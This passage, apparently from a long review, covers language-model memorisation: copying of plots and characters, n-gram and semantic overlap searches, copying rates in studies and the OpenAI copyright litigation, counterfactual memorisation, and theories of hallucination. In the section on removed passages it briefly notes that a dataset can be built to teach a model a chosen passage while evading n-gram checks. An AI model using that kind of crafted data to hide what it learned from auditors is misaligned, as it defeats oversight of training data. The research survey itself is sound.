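During the plateau, the model was developing the attention it needed to look facts up. The researchers tested this by training a new model while forcing it to use the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. According to earlier research Zucchet and colleagues summarise, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, MLP layers there retrieve what the model has stored about the person, and later heads pick out the detail the sentence needs. None of these steps requires the original sentence, so the model can use the detail in whatever sentence it is writing.

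### Keeping the plot and changing the sentences

In fiction, a sequence of events or a cast of characters can survive rewording, and copyright law can protect these as well as exact sentences. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to count how often models reuse them.

The researchers took 118 copyrighted novels that have a summary on the study-guide site CliffsNotes and used GPT-4 to list about 20 important events from each summary. They then gave each tested model an opening based on one of the events and told it to write an original story. They used a smaller model to check which of the listed events appeared in the story, and a text search to find the characters' names, excluding any in the prompt. They counted a story as copying if it had more than five of the events or more than three of the characters.

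For comparison, a separate test gave the models 200 words from one of 16 novels and checked whether the 50 words they wrote next were nearly identical to the book's.

| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, with exact copying blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
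| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The columns use different prompts and cut-offs, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of copying is more common. Comparisons down each column are more useful. A filter that rejects any token that would complete an exact match nearly eliminated near-exact copying but barely changed the copying of events and characters. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, near-exact copying fell, while copying of events and characters rose.

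The event counts are probably too high. When human readers checked a sample, about a third of the events the smaller model had reported weren't in the stories. The character counts were much more reliable.

Newer models seldom copy the wording of stories. *StoryScope* (2026) compared 50,672 stories by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with paired human-written stories. Depending on the model, between 0.07% and 0.32% had near-verbatim overlap, which required a shared run of at least 30 tokens. A story that followed the human story's plot from start to finish in different words would not count as overlap.

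Researchers now often use a language model to judge such similarities. For stories in Urdu, *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) has the judge reduce the original to between four and eight plot points without names, such as "a thirsty animal finds water it cannot reach". The judge then checks how many recur in the same causal order in the generated story. That story counts as memorised if it meets at least two of three thresholds: 60% of the plot points, a score of 0.70 for the theme and a score of 0.80 for the ending. This method catches a retelling with new characters, which a search for names would miss. But the cut-offs are judgement calls, and two fables can share a moral without either copying the other.

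### Tracing a reworded passage

A long exact quotation narrows down the possible sources because few texts contain those words, but a paraphrase usually doesn't. A model that retells a novel's plot may have learned it from the novel, reviews or a study guide. *CopyBench* can't distinguish these sources, because its lists of events come from a study guide that may have been in the models' training data.

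Some similarities probably have no single source. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. It found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, which include character names, places and professions, and that more than half featured a lighthouse. These words are far less common in contemporary English literature. The researchers speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would push the models towards the same safe material, but they haven't tested this.

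Language models may also blend what they have learned. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes something similar in image generators. The generators reproduced their training images when they had little training data and made new ones when they had a lot. In between, a small share of the images matched no training image but appeared repeatedly, as if the generator had merged several memorized images. Language models work differently, so this is only an analogy.

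A better way to identify a source is to compare a model before and after it trains on a text. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) did this in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, using small Llama 3.2 models and translations of historical Dutch literature. They had a language model score similarities in style, narrative voice, character and plot. Training on the books increased similarity in every respect they considered relevant to infringement. But the models' writing was already somewhat similar to the books before training, so a high score for a finished model doesn't prove that it learned from a particular book. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for commercial models because they don't have a version from before the model trained on the text.

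In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) search the training data for passages similar in meaning to a model's output. This method can find paraphrases that a search for matching words would miss, but the closest passage isn't necessarily the one the model learned from.

It is even harder to explain why a model rewords a passage it could have quoted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models can refuse to produce long excerpts and still have the exact wording of books stored in their weights. In *CopyBench*, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored 41.9 and 40.0 out of 100 on questions about the same 16 novels, but Llama produced near-exact text about 26 times as often. GPT-4 may have stored less of the wording, or its post-training or a filter may have kept it from producing that wording.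 The researchers couldn't inspect the model to find out which.

The prompt clearly matters, since a model tends to continue a passage when given its opening words and to answer when given a question. But that doesn't explain why the same prompt leads to a quotation in one model and a retelling in another. One way to test this, which none of the experiments above tried, would be to train a model on both many exact copies of a passage and many paraphrases of it, then vary the prompt, the decoding rule and the post-training one at a time.

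## What a match with training text shows, and how common matches are

To find out whether a model has copied something, researchers search for its output in a large collection of text (a corpus). The search can find a match, but it can't show why the model wrote those words. The number of matches depends on how long a match has to be and which texts are in the corpus. Published rates for ordinary use range from about 15% to roughly one in a million.

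### Searching for the same words

The simplest search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. To check a text for 13-word matches, a program takes words 1 to 13, then words 2 to 14, and so on, and looks up each run in the corpus. To speed this up, programs often use an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are then next to each other in the index, so the program can find them without reading the rest of the corpus.

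Another method finds, for each word of the output, the longest run of words that includes it and also appears in the corpus. Researchers then choose a minimum length and calculate the share of the output that falls in runs at least that long.

Suppose a chatbot writes this 40-word comment on the first Harry Potter novel:

> Rowling opens with a joke. The Dursleys "were proud to say that they were perfectly normal, thank you very much", and the comma before "thank you" makes a polite boast sound like a complaint.

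Suppose too that a search finds the 13-word quotation, the six-word phrase "At the end of the day", and three four-word runs: "opens with a joke", "the comma before the" and "sound like a complaint". The other words match only in shorter runs. The share of text counted as copied depends on the minimum length set for a match.

| Minimum length of a match | Words in matching runs | Share of the text |
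|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 40 | 100% |
| 4 words | 31 | 78% |
| 6 words | 19 | 48% |
| 10 words | 13 | 33% |
| 20 words | 0 | 0% |

With a low minimum, the share includes stock phrases that anyone might write, and with a high one it can leave out a real quotation. If the chatbot had written "completely" instead of "perfectly", the quotation would have split into matching runs of seven and five words, and the share at a ten-word minimum would have fallen from 33% to zero.

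The match rate also depends on the unit counted. The comment contains 28 different runs of 13 words, and only one of them matches. Counting these runs therefore gives a rate of less than 4%, even though a third of the words belong to the match.

### Searching for the same meaning

Neither method can find a paraphrase. The semantic search that Davydov and colleagues developed uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model computes for each passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and a cosine measures how close two lists are. The novelty of an output is its distance from the closest passage in the training data:

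novelty = smallest value of (1 − cosine similarity) across all training passages

In practice the search has three steps:

1. Retrieve the 100 training passages with embeddings most like that of the output.
2. Cut the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, and compare each piece with the retrieved passages using a slower, more precise model.
3. Divide the scores by the median score of human writing that isn't in the training data.

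The last step is necessary because even a new article written by a person resembles something on the web. If a model's text scores 0.66 and new human text scores 0.60, the calibrated score is 1.1, so the model's text is slightly closer to the training data than human writing is.

Davydov and colleagues tried this on SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When SmolLM was given 1,000 tokens of a human-written document to continue, its output scored about 1, the same as new human writing. SmolLM2's output scored slightly higher. Without a prompt, both produced text closer to their training data, but in nearly all of those tests the similarity fell as the pieces got longer, so the models don't seem to have been retelling a single document for hundreds of tokens. Post-training on instructions made the output more novel.

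Semantic search also has limitations. A sentence that gives the wrong year for Google's founding would probably score almost as high as the correct one, because both are about the same thing. Nonsense also counts as novel, since nothing in the training data resembles it. For this reason, Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers when they tested the models on mathematics and factual questions.

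### Overlap in everyday requests

A prefix test gives a model the start of a passage to continue, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google with 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post, a tutorial or a recommendation letter.

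These companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text, none of it newer than March 2022. For each character of a response, they found the longest matching string that contained it and subtracted any overlap with the prompt. They counted strings of at least 50 characters, or about eight words.

Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the text fell in such strings. The researchers found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations, mostly with older models, from two public collections.

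Eight words is not very long. One match, from Llama 3.1 8B, was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people could write independently. Another, from GPT-4o, was part of a sentence about the frequency of microwaves, and it appears on only a handful of web pages. Longer matches are stronger evidence of copying, but they are much less common:

| Minimum length of a match | Responses with at least one match |
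|---|---|
| 30 characters | Almost all |
| 100 characters | About 2.5% |
| 1,000 characters | About 0.01% |

Among the longest matches, Claude 3 Opus produced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku produced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Aerni and colleagues looked at the longest match from each of nine models and found code in six of them.

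Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and overlap in encyclopedia articles was more than 27%. Half of the short stories contained no 50-character match. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) against reproducing existing text cut average overlap for Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to about 6%, but models still sometimes produced matches of 600 to 700 characters.

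Temperature hardly affected the results, although it can greatly change the chance of an exact 50-token copy. One likely reason is that copying a particular passage exactly requires the model to choose the right token at every step, while many different responses can contain a common eight-word phrase. The researchers also compared only temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

### People repeat text too

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues took stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online more recently and checked them for matches with the same web text. The median human text had no 50-character match. For some models and tasks, such matches made up as much as 7.5% of the median output.

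The human-written film reviews were an exception, with an average overlap of more than 7%, because a few people had plagiarised whole reviews. The researchers checked 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from elsewhere.

The human comparison suggests that chance and common phrases don't explain all of the models' overlap. Another test also suggests this, but less convincingly. Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about real events, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, and they attribute the difference to memorisation. But the web text they searched ended in March 2022, before the training data did, so it contained no reports of the later events. A journalist writing about those events would probably have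 matched less of it too.

### Twenty-four matches in 20 million chats

A much larger sample comes from the lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert searched them for the publishers' works and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or about one for every 830,000 conversations.

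According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The lowest rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert presumably used a different denominator. The longest matches were 29 and 43 words. In a parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI's memorandum of the same title gives a rate of at most 0.00007% of conversations, typically with a few dozen words copied.

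These are one side's figures, and the publishers dispute the sample behind them. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the publishers had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were unusable. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI denies breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would settle some or all of the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

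Even if the sample is sound, the rate's denominator includes every kind of conversation, and people mostly ask ChatGPT about things other than old news articles. OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to the court that the publishers had conceded that at least 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to their claims, though it complained that they were backing away from this. If the figure is right, at most 2,000 conversations were relevant, and the 24 cases make up at least 1.2% of them. Estimating how often ChatGPT copies news articles when someone asks about the news requires a rate of this kind, but that rate depends on which conversations count as relevant.

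Tests that asked directly about the publishers' works gave these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert: prompts about 710 random works | No verbatim copying in more than 68,000 outputs |
| OpenAI's expert: over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 works | 2.3% of the content of the works on average |
| Publishers' experts: over 250 million prompts, partly to non-public models | Partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of works, with under 4.4% of each copied on average |

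The rates also depend on OpenAI's safeguards. The company says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of old articles, so a low rate doesn't show how much of the articles the weights contain. The authors' case covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, which are much older than the ones OpenAI offers now.

### Papers written from an abstract

Figures for newer models come from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the phrase "rather than" has become so common in research papers about language technology. The researchers gave three GPT models the titles and abstracts of 400 real papers and had them write the rest. To check that the models weren't reciting the originals, the researchers counted how many 13-word runs in each generated paper also appeared in the real one, excluding any in the abstract.

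In the first drafts, GPT-4o shared 0.27% of its 13-word runs with the source papers from 2019. GPT-6-sol, released in 2026, shared 0.03%. The models had to write about 6,400 words, so 0.27% is about 17 matching runs, which a single shared passage of 29 words would produce. GPT-6-sol's 0.03% is about 2 runs, which a shared passage of 14 words would produce.

The longest matches were mostly entries from reference lists, along with the titles the models had been given and a table of statistics about a well-known dataset. The researchers think GPT-4o scored higher because it repeated parts of the abstract and formatting differences kept their program from excluding those parts.

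Half of the source papers were from 2019, so they were probably in the models' training data. The other half were from 2026, too late for GPT-4o to have trained on them. Overlap was very low for both groups. The researchers found no shared 13-word runs when they compared the generated papers with unrelated papers from the same collection. Three Claude models, tested on a quarter of the papers, had overlaps of 0.02% to 0.06% in their first drafts.

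### Why the rates don't conflict

The studies counted different things, so 15% of a chatbot's text can match the web even though only one conversation in 830,000 contains a copied news article.

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Text searched for matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerni and colleagues, 50 characters or more | Characters | 10 terabytes of web text | 7–15% |
| Aerni and colleagues, 100 characters or more | Responses | 10 terabytes of web text | About 2.5% |
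| OpenAI's expert | Conversations | The news publishers' works | 0.00012% |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues, first drafts by GPT models | Runs of 13 words | One source paper | 0.01–0.27% |

The rate of responses with a 100-character match is about 20,000 times the rate in the court case. Much of the gap comes from the amount of text searched. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. At an average of five kilobytes per article, that is 54 gigabytes, or about half of one percent of the web text that Aerni and colleagues searched. Most conversations would also have had no connection to those articles, and the matches in court were often longer than 100 characters (about 17 words).

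Zamaraeva and colleagues compared each generated paper only with its source paper, to check whether the models were reciting it. Their result shows that the models weren't, but it doesn't show that the writing was new, because a generated paper with a match rate of zero could still contain sentences from many other papers.

None of these rates measures how often chatbots copy in general. The rates for matches of 100 characters or more would be most useful to a student worried about accidental plagiarism, and the court figures would be more useful to a newspaper whose readers might use ChatGPT to get around its paywall.

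### Is unmatched text original?

A search that finds no match shows that the wording isn't in the corpus. Some researchers have also used n-gram novelty to measure creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested that measure by asking 26 professional writers to rate short expressions in passages of fiction. In the main study, half the passages came from the *New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2, wrote the other half from summaries of the *New Yorker* passages.

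The writers judged whether each expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and was original. Saakyan and colleagues called an expression creative only if it passed all three tests.

N-gram novelty measures how hard an expression's words are to predict from the corpus alone. For example, GPT-5 wrote the phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". To score "chairs", the program finds the longest run of words immediately before it that occurs in the corpus. If this is "embarrassed the", which occurs 10,000 times and comes before "chairs" once, the probability of "chairs" is 1 in 10,000. An expression with many such improbable words has high n-gram novelty.

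The writers were more likely to consider an expression creative if it had higher n-gram novelty, but the difference was small. About 9% of their ratings for the most novel quarter were "creative", compared with about 7% for all expressions. They didn't consider the line about the chairs creative, for example, because they thought it didn't fit its context. About a quarter of the expressions they did consider creative had below-average n-gram novelty, including a human author's line, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

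In text by the open models, the more unusual the wording was, the more likely it was to be a mistake. For OLMo 2, each one-standard-deviation increase in novelty reduced the odds that an expression fitted its context by about 38%, while for human authors novelty made no difference. This may be because a model sometimes samples an improbable token, which makes the wording both rarer and more awkward, whereas human authors usually have a reason for choosing an odd word.

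Text without a match isn't always original. It may be a new mistake, as Saakyan and colleagues found, or a paraphrase of training text, which is why Davydov and colleagues search by meaning. The searches also miss any training text that isn't in the corpus. Aerni and colleagues call their match rates a lower bound because the models had probably trained on newer and private text that the researchers couldn't search.

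### Matches that don't come from memory

A match can also occur without memorisation if the text was in the model's context, as when an assistant quotes a web page it has just fetched. Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) describes a complaint by the news network CNN against Perplexity, an AI search company. CNN alleges that Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the same screen showed a request to subscribe.

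A model can also guess a passage correctly, as it does when it continues a numbered list. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tried to detect this by training a classifier on attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers first used the categories of recitation, reconstruction and recollection, but these didn't correspond well to differences in attention. Three other categories worked better: passages the model guesses from its general language ability, passages it recalls because they had many copies in the training data, and passages it doesn't reproduce.

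By this classification, a significant share of the passages that a prefix test would count as memorised were guesses. But the evidence is indirect. The researchers chose the categories because they fitted the attention patterns, so the fit doesn't independently confirm that the model guesses one group and recalls the other. Experiments by Huang and colleagues also suggest that a model may do some of both within a single passage.

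A model can complete a passage even when researchers removed it from the data before training. Liu and colleagues, whose 25-token completion test was described earlier, trained models and found passages that the models could complete. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could complete some of the deleted passages.

Part of the explanation is what counts as removed. Suppose a developer deletes all text that shares a run of 25 tokens with a passage. A copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens would survive, because its longest matching run is only 20 tokens. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, such a copy contributed 0.83 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. A model could therefore still memorize the passage from altered copies after the filter had removed every exact one.

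Liu and colleagues found near-copies like this in ordinary web data, along with passages that the model could complete from much shorter overlaps. They also showed that someone could deliberately build a dataset that teaches a model to complete a chosen passage without containing any long run from it. A developer could then truthfully report that an n-gram search finds no match for the passage in the training data, even though the model learned it there.

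### Training with and without the passage

The most direct way to find out whether a model reproduces a passage because it trained on it is to train another model without it and compare the two. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation:

counterfactual memorisation = average score of models trained with the passage − average score of models trained without it

The score can be the chance of an exact copy or the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. The averages matter because two models trained on identical data can still differ, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the data. These made-up numbers show how the measure works:

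| What the researcher removes | Chance of an exact copy with it | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 copies of an obscure poem | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| A numbered list of chapters | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| One of 1,000 copies of a software licence | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| All 1,000 copies of the licence | 95% | 0% | 95 points |

The comparison shows that the model hardly needed to train on the chapter list to produce it, even though a prefix test would make the list look far more memorised than the poem. The licence is harder to interpret, because leaving out any one copy makes no difference, but the model would never have produced the text if all the copies had been left out. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to measure the effect of one document or of the wording wherever it appears.

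For the wording, they also have to find and remove all the near-copies, which can be an enormous task. The repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined had more than 20,000 variants each on average.

The other obstacle is that testing passages one at a time would take at least one new training run for each. When there are many passages to test, it takes fewer runs to train, say, 100 models, each on a random half of the documents. Each document is then in the training data of about 50 models and missing from about 50, so the same models can be used to test every document. But each model would still have around 500 of the 1,000 copies of the licence, so comparing the models would show no effect for it.

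Researchers can afford to train a small model twice, once with a passage and once without it. The *Hubble* models and the Pythia experiments by Huang and colleagues came close to this comparison, since both included similar models trained without the inserted passages. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model again to find out where one paragraph came from, and outsiders don't have the data to do it.

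A yes-or-no test for memorisation can be unreliable under greedy decoding, because small numerical differences between machines can change the result. This is probably why Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages listed as memorised. Comparing the probabilities of the whole passage would be less sensitive to these differences.

With a finished model, researchers usually have to compare passages instead of models. They check whether the model completes text from its training data more often than similar text it can't have seen, as Cooper and colleagues did with older and newer books by the same authors. If a model completed 5% of the passages from its training data and 1% of equally predictable new ones, about four-fifths of the completions from its training data would probably be due to training, though the comparison couldn't show which ones.

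## Why limited evidence and limited memory lead to invention

A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. The form of the answer is much easier to learn, because many biographies put a date after "was born on". Suppose a prompt stops at "Marta Lindqvist was born on", and the training data never gave this imaginary chemist's birthday. The model still has to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, and its average pre-training penalty is lowest, at ln 365 or about 5.9, if it spreads the probability evenly over the 365 dates. Whichever date the decoding rule picks has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

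In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a statement is valid. Their argument goes as follows:

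1. Take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into valid ones and errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they would be for the training text, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the model's probabilities to take the test. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.
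4. If an error passes, the model gives that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it.
5. If a valid statement fails, the model gives it too little probability. Probabilities add up to one, so the rest must be somewhere else. In a calibrated model it lies on other low-probability statements, and nearly all of those are errors.

Both kinds of mistake on the test therefore lead to errors in the model's writing:

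error rate ≥ 2 × share of test items misjudged − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − miscalibration

The 2 is there because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the test. Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and the share of real text they account for. Pre-training pushes this difference towards zero. If the model gave these statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would lower the average penalty, so a flexible enough model would learn to do that.

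Only one date is valid for Lindqvist's birthday, and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. This is wrong only for the valid items, which make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date passes the threshold, so miscalibration is zero, and the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

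The bound is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid answers. A yes-or-no question has one of each, so the middle term is 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. The proof of the bound doesn't depend on the transformer design or on writing one token at a time. It assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real text to raise the error rate.

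### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a rate for a whole class of facts, you need to know how often a question will be about a fact that was never in the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who come up only once. If the statements are in random order, there is a 20% chance that the last one is among those 200, and so is about someone the other 999 don't mention. The next statement therefore also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

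For random facts with N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ share of examples seen once − 2 / (possible errors per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − miscalibration

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a completion model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. With perfect calibration, correction terms lower this bound to about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher bound under these assumptions.

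In the theory, a model could store all the once-seen facts perfectly and still make errors about people who never came up in the training text. Real models seldom memorise a passage after one encounter, so they probably get many of the once-seen facts wrong too. The theory assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users who ask more about obscure people would see more errors.

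Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records repeated. Each model then generated 10,000 records. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound.

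A bigram model can also invent a record by joining the start of one film's entry to the end of another's. Less repetition probably meant more distinct films to mix up, so missing evidence may not be the only reason for the rise. Miao and Kearns also found the relationship in transformers they fine-tuned on biographies.

The theory fits some everyday experience. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear often in training text. A date of death may appear in a single obituary. The theory fits less well with the fact that models have often invented references to books and articles, because most publications are mentioned several times, on the writers' own web pages and in other papers' reference lists.

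This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of an unsuitable model is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both. It will therefore get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

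### When the facts don't fit

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a case where no evidence is missing. The training data contain every fact and no mistakes, and any other claim counts as false. The facts are random and make up a tiny fraction of all plausible claims. Given a claim, the model returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is one of the facts. A model with enough memory could store every fact and never be wrong. Guo and Li work out the best that a model with less memory can do.

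A model can save memory by accepting some false claims. Imagine a huge supply of random rules, each of which accepts a fraction q of all claims. The chance that a given rule happens to accept all n facts is qⁿ, so it would take about (1/q)ⁿ rules to find one that does. Recording which rule it was takes n × log₂(1/q) bits:

memory per fact = log₂(1/q) bits

A model that accepts one false claim in eight needs 3 bits per fact, and one that accepts one in 1,024 needs 10. Each halving of the share of false claims accepted takes another bit per fact, and no finite amount of memory brings that share to zero when the supply of plausible claims is unlimited. Guo and Li prove that no method that accepts all the facts can do better when facts are sparse enough. Programmers have made the same trade-off since 1970 with Bloom filters, compact tables that recognise every item on a list but sometimes accept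 an item that isn't on it.

Guo and Li show that, at least under the logarithmic penalty that developers commonly use to train confidence scores, there is only one optimal way for a model with limited memory to assign them. It gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a fraction q of the false claims exactly that confidence too, and gives all other false claims zero. Forgetting some facts, or giving doubtful claims a middling confidence, would use the memory less efficiently. As a result, no cutoff can accept the facts without also accepting the false claims that share their score.

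To test this, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave most other strings confidence scores near zero, but scored some as high as the real ones. In a model with one parameter per string, the scores were about 12% less memory-efficient than the theoretical optimum. When Guo and Li increased the training penalty for failing to recognise real strings, the models recognised those strings more reliably but also accepted more false ones.

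Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model, came within 14% to 22% of the optimum when fine-tuned on 10,000 random identification numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Pre-training made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off. All these models classified whole strings as true or false, which is simpler than writing an answer one token at a time.

### Giving up some facts to avoid false ones

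A model can also reduce its errors by recognising only some of the facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a bound for this case, using the same closed world of random facts:

false-positive rate ≥ exp(−(R + h(a)) / a)

Here a is recall, the share of true claims the model accepts, and R is the information its scores carry per fact, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The term h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) measures the uncertainty about whether the model accepts a given fact. It is zero at full recall and 0.69 at half recall.

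With R = 3, the bound at full recall is exp(−3), or about 5%. At half recall it is exp(−(3 + 0.69) / 0.5) = exp(−7.39), or about 0.06%. The table also gives the bound for other levels of recall and for twice the memory.

| Share of true claims accepted | Minimum share of false claims accepted, R = 3 | Same, R = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| 75% | 0.87% | 0.016% |
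| 50% | 0.06% | 0.00015% |

These percentages are shares of all the false claims that someone could put to the model, not of the answers it gives. Each person has 364 false birthdays, so accepting 5% of them means accepting about 18 false dates along with the true one. If the model then picked one of its accepted dates at random, it would be wrong about 95% of the time. At half recall, it would accept an average of 0.23 false dates and 0.5 true ones per person, so about 31% of the accepted dates would be false. (Birthdays are only a rough fit, since the bound is for facts much sparser than one in 365 and doesn't assume exactly one per person.)

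The memory available for facts like these can be much smaller than the model's total capacity, because the earlier limit of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter covers everything the weights store, including grammar and general knowledge. Xu and colleagues extend their bound to a world that has both arbitrary facts and rules. For example, if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a rule implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned the rule doesn't need to store that third fact, but the rule takes up memory that could have gone to arbitrary facts.

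Xu and colleagues trained small transformers, of 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters, on made-up facts that each linked two symbols by a relation, with rules that combined two facts into a third. When they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 without changing the number of training examples, models of a given size generally accepted more false claims. Larger models did better. These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the researchers didn't measure how much information the weights held about rules and how much about facts.

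### Validity against breadth

Another branch of theory concerns programs that may write any text that is valid and new. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a collection that the program knows. The opponent reveals the strings one at a time, and after each one the program must output a valid string it hasn't been shown. The program wins if it makes no more errors after some point.

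Suppose the possible languages are the even numbers, the multiples of four and the multiples of eight, and the opponent has revealed 8, 16 and 24. A cautious program outputs 32, which is valid in all three. A bolder one outputs 10, which is valid only if the language is the even numbers. The cautious program never makes an error, but it misses most of the even numbers if the opponent picked that language, until the opponent reveals more.

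Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can win this game for any countable collection of languages (one whose languages could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), even when the examples never determine which language the opponent picked. But the program's outputs may cover only a vanishingly small fraction of that language. According to Kalai and colleagues, this result and later work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that for many collections, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

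Covering only part of the language is easier. Kleinberg and Wei later found a method that works for any countable collection of languages, covers at least half of the target language and makes only finitely many errors. No method can guarantee more than half, because the program gets no credit for strings the opponent has already revealed.

Panigrahi and colleagues let the program keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection for which a program can keep its errors down to that rate but no lower. They also construct one for which the opponent can prevent any program from ever producing a valid string. These collections are uncountable and were constructed for the proofs, so they don't give an error rate for any chatbot.

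In the game, the most cautious strategy would be to repeat only passages from error-free training text. A model that did this would never invent anything, but it couldn't write anything new either.

### Does a model have to invent?

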